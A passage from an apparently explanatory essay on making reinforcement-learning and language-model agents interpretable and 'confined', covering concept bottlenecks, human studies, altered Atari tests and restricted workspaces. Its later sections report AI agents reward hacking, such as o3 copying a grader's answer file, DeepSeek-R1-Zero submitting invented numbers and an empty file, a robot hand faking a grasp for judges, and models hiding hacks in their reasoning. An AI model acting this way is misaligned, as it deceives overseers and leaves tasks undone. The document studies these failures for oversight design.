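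One reason is that such studies require time, varied participants and ethical review, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) points out. The paper proposes measuring a policy's readability without people, using the time and memory a computer needs to run it. These numbers are useful for comparing policies of the same kind, but they don't measure meaning, so the MsPacman tree would probably score well despite its unnamed features.

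The best-known human experiments are discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked several thousand people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either how it calculated its estimate or only the estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

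Newer studies with concept bottlenecks found more encouraging results, but only under certain conditions. Bogani and colleagues had 363 people classify emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 others classify photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
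|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any kind of help than with none, but adding concepts made no clear difference to the overall score. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the opposite of what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found. The display may be part of the reason, since six coloured boxes are easier to take in than a calculation, and Bogani and colleagues limited the list to six to make it easy to take in.

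Being able to change concepts helped mainly with the sparrows. People answered correctly for 88% of the photographs where they had changed a concept and 79% of those where they hadn't, but there was no such difference for emails. People can see whether a bird has a striped chest, but judging whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. Even with the sparrows, people corrected only 33% of the concepts the extractor got wrong, and they also changed 5% of those it got right.

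About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answer. The remaining people may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. These more active users also rated the model slightly lower on one of eight questions about trust, which may be reasonable for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time.

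Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found little benefit from corrections. They asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. For some players, the model often misread aces and sevens because it had learned them from cards with a different design.

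In Blackjack, seeing the accurate model's concepts as well as its advice raised the share of turns on which players chose the best move from 85% to 91%. Correcting concepts brought no statistically significant gain in either task, and in Blackjack it made people agree with the model more often, sometimes when the model was wrong. The dermatologists' corrections usually made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model give weight to different concepts. This problem is much less visible in automated tests like those of Koh and colleagues, where a program replaces every wrong concept with its true value and so doesn't have to choose which ones to correct.

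The dermatologists agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and 82% of the others. The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues infer that corrections help people trust it to the right degree. It seems at least as likely that the doctors changed concepts on images where they already disagreed with the model.

All of these studies concern single judgements. There is far less evidence about whether people can read an agent's long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Qian and Zhao showed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning the tree for MsPacman and asked them to work out which action it would produce in four situations. They conclude that their method improves human understanding, but everyone read the same tree, so the study cannot show that it was easier to understand than an alternative. The task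 also tests only whether people can follow the tree's rules. They could get every answer right without knowing what any feature means or whether the agent relies on a shortcut.

The closest evidence from human participants for the Pong repair comes from two classifier studies that Furby and colleagues describe. People chose which concepts to remove from a model after the links between concepts had changed since training. Their choices worked better than random removal and nearly as well as automatic methods. A direct test would give one group the decision trees of several agents, some with a shortcut like the one in Pong, give other groups importance maps or only recordings of play, and count how many shortcuts each group finds. Until someone runs this test, the claim that readable features help people catch misaligned agents rests mostly on experts inspecting their own systems.

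### What the overseer's view leaves out

Tracing a path through the agent's decision tree can reveal a feature that the agent uses badly, but not one that is missing. For example, the delivery robot breaks a vase on the short route because its features don't include the vase. The path might show that the robot chose that route because it is shorter and the doors are open. A person who compares this with the intended reason will find nothing wrong, and the path is the same whether or not a vase is there. If the person's screen shows only the robot's features, it won't show the broken vase either.

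This can distort training as well as inspection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a written reward. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. In an example that OpenAI published alongside the work, a simulated robot hand placed itself between an object and the camera, so that it seemed to be grasping the object when it wasn't.

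Some of the hand's movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position. People preferred those clips, so training made such movements more common, even if the hand had no understanding of its judges. The judges need not have been careless, because the picture did not show depth clearly. Asking more people to watch the same clips would not have solved the problem, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

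The repair in Pong took information away from the agent, while the repair for the simulated hand gave people more information. Designers therefore have good reason to choose the agent's list of features separately from its overseers' list, even though a single list is simpler. A short list for the agent removes misleading cues and makes its decisions easier to follow, but its overseers need to see more, including some things that affect neither the agent's choices nor its reward.

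The extra information could come from a second camera or from visits to the place where the agent works. If the robot breaks a vase on half of all days, five visits on randomly chosen days have about a 97% chance of catching it. If it breaks one on 4% of days, overseers would need 74 visits for a 95% chance, so a permanent camera would be more practical. Overseers can't watch everything a camera records, and too much detail may make them worse at spotting mistakes, as it seems to have done with the apartment prices. They could read the named features most of the time and compare them with the full recording for a random sample of days.

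Adding the second camera to training would correct the first trick, but the agent could then learn to put the hand in a position that looks like a grasp from both angles. At least one view should stay out of training, so that people can check the result from an angle the agent has not been trained on.

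## Testing the agent on altered tasks

Designers can train an agent on the ordinary task, then change one thing about the task that stayed the same throughout training and see whether the agent still copes. This test doesn't require anyone to read the policy, so it works for both confined agents and agents that see every pixel.

### Why an easier version is a better test

If an agent does badly on a harder version of its task, it may have learned the wrong cue, or the new version may be too hard. Testing on an easier version mostly rules out the second explanation. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. If all the cars stop, an agent that crosses by avoiding them should score more. If an agent that used to cross 31 times no longer crosses at all, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

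Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because an agent that ignored the cars and always walked straight ahead could also do well once the cars stopped. Failure does not always mean that the agent relied on a shortcut, since the change may have removed its usual source of reward or produced input it had never seen.

### Changing one thing at a time

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built *HackAtari*, a benchmark of altered Atari games, for these tests. They could not edit the games' source code, so their program overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours and other cells control their speeds. Setting the colour cells to zero turns every car black and leaves the traffic otherwise unchanged, so any drop in the agent's score must be due to the change in colour.

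Designers also have to check that an edit takes effect. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, and the game rewrites one of them at every step, so changing that one does nothing.

A raw score can mislead if the change also alters how many points are on offer. In one version of the game Asterix, random play earns 2,062 points instead of 219. The usual remedy is to subtract the random score each time:

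change = [(score after − random after) − (score before − random before)] / |score before − random before|

One pixel-reading agent's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594 in this version, a loss of 35% in raw score and 58% by the formula.

Training a new agent on the altered game also helps to check that the game is learnable. *HackAtari* trained agents on pixel input for 10 million frames with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It also had at least three people play each game.

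| Change | Agent on original game | Same agent on altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |

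The MsPacman result is the most informative. An agent can learn the other maze about as well as the original, so the collapse must come from what the first agent learned. In Boxing, people also scored worse after the change, so the change did not simplify the game. The Kangaroo result is ambiguous because even the agent trained without monkeys scored nothing. It never climbed far enough to discover that reaching the joey earns points. The first agent's zero might therefore reflect a learned preference for punching monkeys, or just a failure to find the only reward left.

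### Seventeen games, with people for comparison

A year later, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The text mentions 30 variations, but the appendix lists 32. Most agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. The researchers then tested them without further training, for 30 episodes on each version of each game.

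To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each person to one game. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and one altered version for another 15. The study covered 15 games, with at least eight people per game. The paper gives the total number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.

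People scored higher on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. In Kangaroo without its dangers, their average rose from 460 to 2,431. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in MsPacman with a different maze, although people in the earlier, smaller study had improved in that game. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A group that played the original game in both sessions would have shown how much. But practice is unlikely to account for a fivefold rise in Kangaroo, and several changes, such as stopping the traffic, make a game easier by design.

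### Results by type of agent

The study measures performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a professional game tester. Five types of agent that read pixels, including PPO, lost between 1.0 and 1.4 points. IMPALA, a pixel-reading agent with a more complex network, lost 0.5. Agents that received objects instead of pixels lost 0.6 or 0.7. SCoBots, whose decision trees read relations between objects, lost 0.2.

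Delfosse and colleagues describe the SCoBots result as a 20% drop, meaning 20% of a professional's score rather than of SCoBots' own. A rough calculation from the scores in the appendix puts SCoBots at about 0.54 times a professional's score before the changes and 0.35 after, a loss of about a third. IMPALA fell from about 2.0 to 1.5, a loss of a quarter. SCoBots lost the fewest points, but IMPALA kept a larger share of its performance and still scored higher than a professional on average.

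Counting games partly avoids this problem. The next table covers the 15 variations that people also played. It gives the number in which an agent's score, after subtracting the score from random play, fell by less than 30%. Three of the 15 variations changed only how something looked, and the other 12 changed how the game worked.

| Agent | Held up when looks changed | Held up when gameplay changed |
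|---|---|---|
| PPO, reading pixels | 0 of 3 | 1 of 12 |
| IMPALA, reading pixels | 0 of 3 | 5 of 12 |
| PPO, reading a list of objects | 3 of 3 | 3 of 12 |
| SCoBots | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 |

Object lists help most clearly when colours change. When the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 with pixels but stayed at 87 with an object list. However, these lists came from the game's memory, which gives the boxer's correct position whatever its colour. An extractor working from camera images might miss a repainted boxer.

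Confinement helped less when gameplay changed. Both confined agents collapsed in Bank Heist, Frostbite, MsPacman and Seaquest, and neither scored anything in Kangaroo even before the change. One of SCoBots' six successes was in Pong, against an opponent that stays still while the ball approaches the agent. Earlier SCoBots failed against an invisible opponent until people removed the opponent from the feature list, so the agents in this test probably used the shortened list. If so, their success in Pong depended on someone spotting the shortcut.

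### Freeway, before and after

Freeway shows how much agents with similar inputs can differ.

| Player | Original | All cars black | All cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | not tested | 36 | not tested |
| PPO, reading pixels | 31 | 25 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA, reading pixels | 33 | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| PPO, reading a list of objects | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoBots | 30 | 30 | 41 | 41 |

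The agent with the object list lost no points to the black cars, but it never crossed the road once the cars stopped. It may have learned to move when a car reached a certain place, which no longer happened. SCoBots crossed more often after the cars stopped than before. They also start from a list of objects, so the list alone cannot explain their success. Their relations or their decision tree may have helped, but the study does not separate their effects.

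The last two columns show that relying on one variation can be misleading. IMPALA looks robust and pixel-based PPO does not when all the cars are stopped, but the order reverses when the cars are stopped at the edge, although both changes should make crossing easy.

These comparisons support a modest benefit from confinement, but its size is hard to estimate. PPO and IMPALA both read pixels, yet the gap between their losses (0.7) is as large as the gap between PPO with pixels and PPO with an object list (0.6), so something other than the input matters at least as much. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may be responsible. The researchers also took the SCoBots and object-list agents ready-made from earlier projects. Isolating the effect of confinement would require training the same network by the same method for the same time and changing only the feature list.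 The study's title is also broader than its evidence supports, since each agent was a small system that had learned a single game.

### Hiding the background

Designers can confine an agent more loosely by hiding parts of the picture. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, drew a box around each object, blacked out everything else, and gave the result to an ordinary image-reading network. They tried four kinds of mask:

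- Object masks keep the original picture inside each box.
- Binary masks make every box plain white, so the agent sees only where objects are and how large.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

On the unaltered games, masked agents matched or beat agents that saw the whole screen. They also did better in Pong against the idle opponent, where the highest possible score is 21. Agents with object masks scored 20 and those with the other masks scored between 8 and 12, while agents given ordinary pixels scored −4. The most tightly confined agent, which was given a list of object properties, scored −21. Blüml and colleagues explain that image-reading networks give more weight to things that are close together, such as the ball and the paddle it bounces off. A list doesn't create this bias, and the opponent's height is just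 another number in it.

In the 2025 study, however, agents with object masks and binary masks never crossed the road in Freeway once the cars stopped, while those with class masks averaged 32 crossings. Hiding more information also does not consistently help or hurt. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, agents with object masks, which preserve colour, lost more than half their score, but agents with binary masks, which hide colour, lost almost nothing.

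The masks also show how a harmful omission can go unnoticed in the original task. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks, but the masks hide them. In the ordinary game, masked agents and agents that saw everything both scored about 8,000. In a version with a straight river, the agents that saw everything scored 6,689, while the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932, probably because they had memorized the original river's course. A designer who compared only the ordinary scores would have concluded that the agent does not need to see the banks.

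In MsPacman, masked agents scored between 4,549 and 7,188 even though the masks hide the maze, compared with 3,174 for the full screen. But in the 2025 study, changing the maze cut the scores of both the masked agents and the full-screen PPO agent from more than 4,000 points to fewer than 600. The full-screen agent had not learned to navigate even though it could see the maze, so adding walls to a feature list would not be enough if training never gives the agent a reason to use them.

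### Attempts to close the gap

Delfosse and colleagues suggest giving agents more of the structure that people bring to a game, such as a model of what causes what. Language models might supply some of it by defining concepts, but the results so far are mixed. *GRAIL* (2026) compared agents that follow logical rules over concepts, each of which needs a precise definition, such as how near two objects must be to count as close. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, agents scored 3,683 with an expert's definitions, 1,112 with GPT-4o's, and 910 with Claude's. An ordinary network scored 1,045. The paper's own method, which learns the definitions during training, matched or beat the expert's. Newer language models may write much better definitions. The agents in this comparison also trained on the simplified game, so their scores don't show whether agents trained on the original could adapt to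 it.

Varying the training data may help confined agents more than others. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) trained agents on examples from the game Seaquest that contained at most one object of each type, or at most two, and tested them with more. Agents with symbolic descriptions of the scene performed better than pixel-based ones, and improved considerably when the training examples included up to two objects of each type instead of one. Adding objects is a milder change than stopping the traffic in Freeway, because the rules of the game stay the same.

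Better tests are also becoming easier to build. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites Atari-style games from scratch, so researchers can edit the rules and combine several changes more easily than by overwriting a game's memory. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents on Breakout with every combination of five player colours and five block colours, instead of a single recolouring. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of describing objects relative to one another, trained each agent five times on 13 games before altering the games. Delfosse and colleagues point out that as such tests become standard, designers may start tuning agents to pass them. Keeping some variations secret until the end would reduce this risk.

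Designers of a confined agent can use its feature list to choose tests. For each feature, they can build a version of the task in which that feature no longer predicts the right action. With 12 features, that makes 12 single changes and 66 pairs, which is manageable in a simulator. A pixel agent has no such list of possible cues. But the River Raid agents failed because of something their masks left out, which tests based only on the feature list would have missed. Designers also need to alter things the agent cannot see, starting with whatever they removed from the list.

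## Applying the idea to language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that each learned one game. A language-model agent is a general model, trained on a large amount of text, that works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the results so far, runs a command, edits a file or clicks on something, and then reads what happened. Nobody can give such an agent a feature list as short as a Pong player's. Its input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. People can read any one of these inputs but can't check what the agent would do with all of them.

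Designers can still confine such an agent in three ways. They can limit which files, websites and tools it can access. They can describe its surroundings in a structured form, such as a list of the buttons on a screen instead of a screenshot. They can build named concepts into the model itself, so that its output depends on them.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents exploit what they can see. Thirteen models did multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, in a workspace with a command line and no internet access. A grader outside the workspace recomputed the right answers, and a log recorded every file the agent read or changed. Following common practice, Thaman left grading scripts and related files where the agent could access them.

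In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file containing the grader's answers, and copied them in two commands. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 did the task honestly. Confinement worked here because only the exploit needed the file.

The next table shows the share of runs that contained an exploit for seven of the models. The harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

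| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The newest of these models are about a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but only R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning. Comparing the two suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although their later training also differed in other ways.

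Thaman then tried four changes to the workspace, first separately and then together.

| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protected grading files and strict checks on output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Removing unneeded files, the change most like a feature list, prevented more than a third of the exploits. That change also made the task folder read-only, so some of the effect may come from limiting what agents could change. With all four changes, agents completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference that chance could easily explain.

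File restrictions do less against exploits that an agent can guess. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script looked only for three numbers and a model file, and submitted invented numbers and an empty file. Without the script, it couldn't have been certain this would work, but it might still have guessed, because a language model has seen many such scripts during its earlier training. Unlike a Pong agent that isn't given the opponent's position, a language model already has knowledge that file restrictions can't remove. Recomputing the numbers, as Thaman's outside grader did, catches this exploit whether or not the agent has read the script.

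Hiding the grading can also make agents more likely to cheat. Thaman linked tasks into chains where each step used the previous step's results. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, and Thaman suggests that agents take shortcuts more often when they can't verify their own work. Longer chains are also harder, so this is only one possible explanation. All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 commands instead of 12. This fits the earlier example of the blind agent that turned to an exploit once honest work earned too little reward. Designers should therefore remove the answers but leave whatever helps an agent do and check its work.

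### Restricted workspaces in training

An exploit does more damage during training, because the reward reinforces it. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes exploits that arose while training Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work. Some agents found answers in grading files that had appeared in the workspace too early. Others found the original dataset and its answers on public websites. The team now adds grading files only after the agent's process has stopped, and checks agents' outside searches for leaked answers.

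In an audit of 4,352 runs, the team confirmed four hacks (about 0.1%), all on the same task. The team gives no rate without the safeguards, so their effect is unknown. The audit counted a hack only when reviewers could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

The Accio Team also found that a restriction can create an exploit if it makes a task impossible. Some tasks required agents to interpret images without a working tool, and graders sometimes rewarded plausible answers that agents had made up. When a required tool doesn't work, an agent may also pass by reading the underlying database. A team that selects training tasks by how often agents pass them could then select such a task and train agents to use the exploit.

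*IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes similar precautions for a coding agent. In many coding tasks, an agent must fix a fault in a real project, and the project's saved history often contains the fix. The researchers delete all history after the point where the task begins. They also block the agent's attempts to fetch existing solutions or hidden tests, and tell it when they have blocked a command so that it can try something else. They audit finished runs and exclude confirmed hacks from training. Their main account gives no figures for how much any of these precautions reduced hacking.

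For tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, IQuest Research creates a fresh workspace containing only the compiled program and its documentation. This comes closest to a feature list, because the workspace starts empty and designers add what the agent needs. Blocking rules instead start from everything the agent could reach and remove known ways to cheat, so a route nobody has thought of stays open.

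*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "information barrier" that restricts what the reward-writing model sees, not what the agent sees. The system creates training tasks for agents that operate a computer. One model prepares the computer's starting state and an example of the finished task. A second model sees the instructions and both states, but not the first model's scripts, and writes a program that scores the agent's result. If one model did both jobs, the program would tend to check whether the agent had repeated that model's own steps instead of whether it had done the task.

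The agent that learns from these scores sees raw screenshots. Many of its tasks take place in 94 imitation web applications, which provide their data to the scoring program in structured form. Like the rubrics for chatbots, this design confines the reward to named quantities, but not the agent's input.

### A list of elements or a picture of the screen

An agent that operates a phone or computer can receive the screen as a picture or as an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on screen. The operating system keeps this list for screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind people. Each entry gives an element's type, its position, whether it responds to a tap, and any text or description. The tree resembles the object lists that *OCAtari* supplies for Atari games.

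A tree can contain information that a picture leaves unclear. *Tactile* (2026), a design for computer-using agents, points out that a screenshot with the word "Send" on it usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button. A tree also helps an overseer, because the log can record that the agent pressed "Send" rather than the coordinates of a click.

However, app developers write these descriptions for screen readers and often leave them out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset used to train phone agents. Of the elements they counted as needing a description, only 57% had one. The share was 72% for buttons, 58% for images, and 27% for input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches. Counting the hint text inside empty fields raised the figure for input controls only to 31%.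 The overall and image figures are slightly too low because some images are decorative and need no description.

An element without a description still appears in the tree, but the agent may learn only that there is a tappable image at a certain position. Among tappable graphics with no text, 63% had a description. If a task required three such graphics and each had an independent 63% chance of having a description, all three would have one only 25% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because some developers describe nearly everything and others hardly anything.

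Ordinary test scores can hide this weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the tappable graphics people had used while demonstrating tasks were 9 percentage points more likely to have a description than the others on the same screens. An agent tested on such tasks therefore faces better-described targets than it would elsewhere on the screen.

Direct comparisons of success rates are scarce. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar website. The agent completed 13 of 104 tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot. Instructions that an attacker planted on the page misled it in 9 runs with the tree alone and 11 with both. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the experiment did not test screenshots alone, so it provides little evidence about which form is better.

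Other researchers chose between the two mainly for practical reasons. *RiOSWorld* (2025) used screenshots because agents in preliminary tests could generally do its tasks with screenshots alone. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that including the tree could add thousands of tokens to each step and cause long delays in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite. The tree reduced the number of steps in some programs but not others. *OS-Omni* (2026) used screenshots in its main tests because every platform provides them, while trees can be incomplete or missing. It also notes a trend towards agents that work from screenshots.

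No published experiment appears to test whether agents hack less with a tree than with a screenshot. They might, because a tree leaves out colours, images and other possible shortcuts. But the designers of a confined agent normally choose what to leave out, whereas here thousands of developers have determined it unintentionally.

*Tactile* combines the two forms. Its agent uses the tree when it can, then tries recognising text in the picture, and finally uses the picture itself. These fallbacks are sensible for getting work done, but they end the confinement, because the picture may show any cue missing from the tree. To keep the agent confined, designers would have to make it stop and ask for help when the tree is not enough. It might have to stop often, because so many input controls lack a description.

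### Why readable reasoning is not enough

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer cannot rely on this text as fully as on the path through a decision tree, because the path determines the tree's action and the text is just another output of the network. The model reads its own text as it continues, so the text often affects what it does next, but its choice also depends on internal numbers that the text may not describe. Training mostly rewards good results, whether or not the stated reasons are the real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to support building explanations into a model during training instead of looking for them afterwards.

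The written reasoning is still useful evidence. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale for 72% of exploits, often that the exploit would save time. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that four small models hid or disguised between about 30% and nearly 100% of their confirmed hacks in their reasoning.

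### Building named concepts into a language model

The first concept bottlenecks for text were mostly for classification. In some, another language model proposes the concepts (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026). *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs. This is a bigger problem for a model that generates text, because a list of topics and tones doesn't determine the next word. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of large language models.

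Guide Labs announced one such model in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*). It has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Madsen and colleagues explain how it chooses a word.

1. An ordinary network reads the text and produces a long list of numbers, h, for each position.
2. A concept module estimates how strongly each of more than 33,000 named concepts is present. It multiplies each estimate by a list of numbers learned for that concept, and adds the results to get k.
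3. It does the same for a larger set of unnamed concepts to get u. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's account of running the model, gives their number as 101,196.
4. Whatever the concepts fail to capture becomes the remainder, e = h − k − u.
5. The model scores each possible word from the three parts:

score of a word = k·w + u·w + e·w.

Here w is the list of numbers for that word, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Because the score is a sum, people can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to it. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running, without retraining it.

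The named concepts come from a separate program that labelled the training text passage by passage. Training penalises the model for wrong concept estimates, for a large remainder, and for overlap between the named and unnamed parts. To limit leakage, training also replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels, always at first and less often later. Madsen and colleagues had another language model score how well a sample of concepts' names matched the words those concepts promote most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5.

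Concepts make up about 88% of the total size of these contributions, and the remainder makes up about 12%. The 88% counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from concepts people can read. For example, if named concepts contribute 2 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, concepts account for 89% of the total but named concepts for only 22%.

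The model is also much less confined than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The remainder is defined as whatever is left over, so k, u and e always add up to h unless someone changes or removes one of them. The module therefore separates the information into parts without removing any of it. Randomly dropping the remainder during training discourages the model from relying on it, but the unnamed concepts can still carry a great deal of information.

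The position of the concept module also matters. SCoBots compute named features first, and their policy uses only those features. In Steerling-8B, the main network processes the full text, and the concept module, which makes up 4% of the parameters, comes just before the output. The module can show that the concept "medicine" made a word more likely, but not why the main network activated that concept. If a file contained a cue for an exploit, the main network would still process it. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. *Gated Concept Adapters* places concepts at several depths of the network, but its model learns these concepts on its own, so people still have to work out what they mean.

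### What the concepts cost in performance

On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of that gap may come from less training and some from the concept module. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module slightly lowers performance and that this effect does not grow with scale.

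This is encouraging, but the trend looks better than it is because the concept list was the same size for every model. It made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, a handicap that shrank as the models grew. The full-size model also did slightly worse than expected from the small ones. Its prediction error was 2.72 instead of the expected 2.61, and 88% of its output came from concepts instead of 92%.

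No published test appears to show whether a model like this hacks less than an ordinary one. Researchers could give both models the tasks from Thaman's benchmark and count the exploits, then suppress concepts related to grading or shortcuts and count again. They would also have to check that honest work didn't suffer. An eight-billion-parameter model may be too weak for many of the tasks.

### The competition from unconfined models

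General models that read raw input have improved quickly, so a confined design must offer benefits that justify falling behind them. Wang and colleagues trained agents on screenshots and tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This raised a smaller model's success rate from 54.5% to 62.1% and a larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%. After training, the smaller model performed about as well as the untrained larger one, which has about ten times as many parameters. GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, scored 78.7% in the same comparison.

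Wang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of training environments from 10 to 80 produced gains that more practice in the same few environments could not. An agent that reads screenshots can start practising in a new program immediately, but if an agent relies on an accessibility tree, someone first has to check that the program's elements are properly described and fill in what is missing.

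Restricting files reduces performance the least. In Thaman's tests it had no clear effect on success, and designers can apply it to the newest model. Using a concept-bottleneck model sacrifices far more than the 10% gap, because that gap is measured against other small open models. A company choosing an agent would compare it with the strongest model available to buy, which the company can't convert into a concept-bottleneck model.

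A confined design is most likely to work in a narrow job that doesn't need the strongest model. Suppose an agent only copies test results into one hospital records program. Its designers could write the missing descriptions for a few dozen fields and check each one by hand. If the agent reached a field without a description, it could leave the entry to a nurse. Nobody could check every description in advance for a general assistant that has to work in any program. Its designers would do better to give it access to the screen, keep answers and unneeded files out of its reach, and give its overseers a structured log of its actions.
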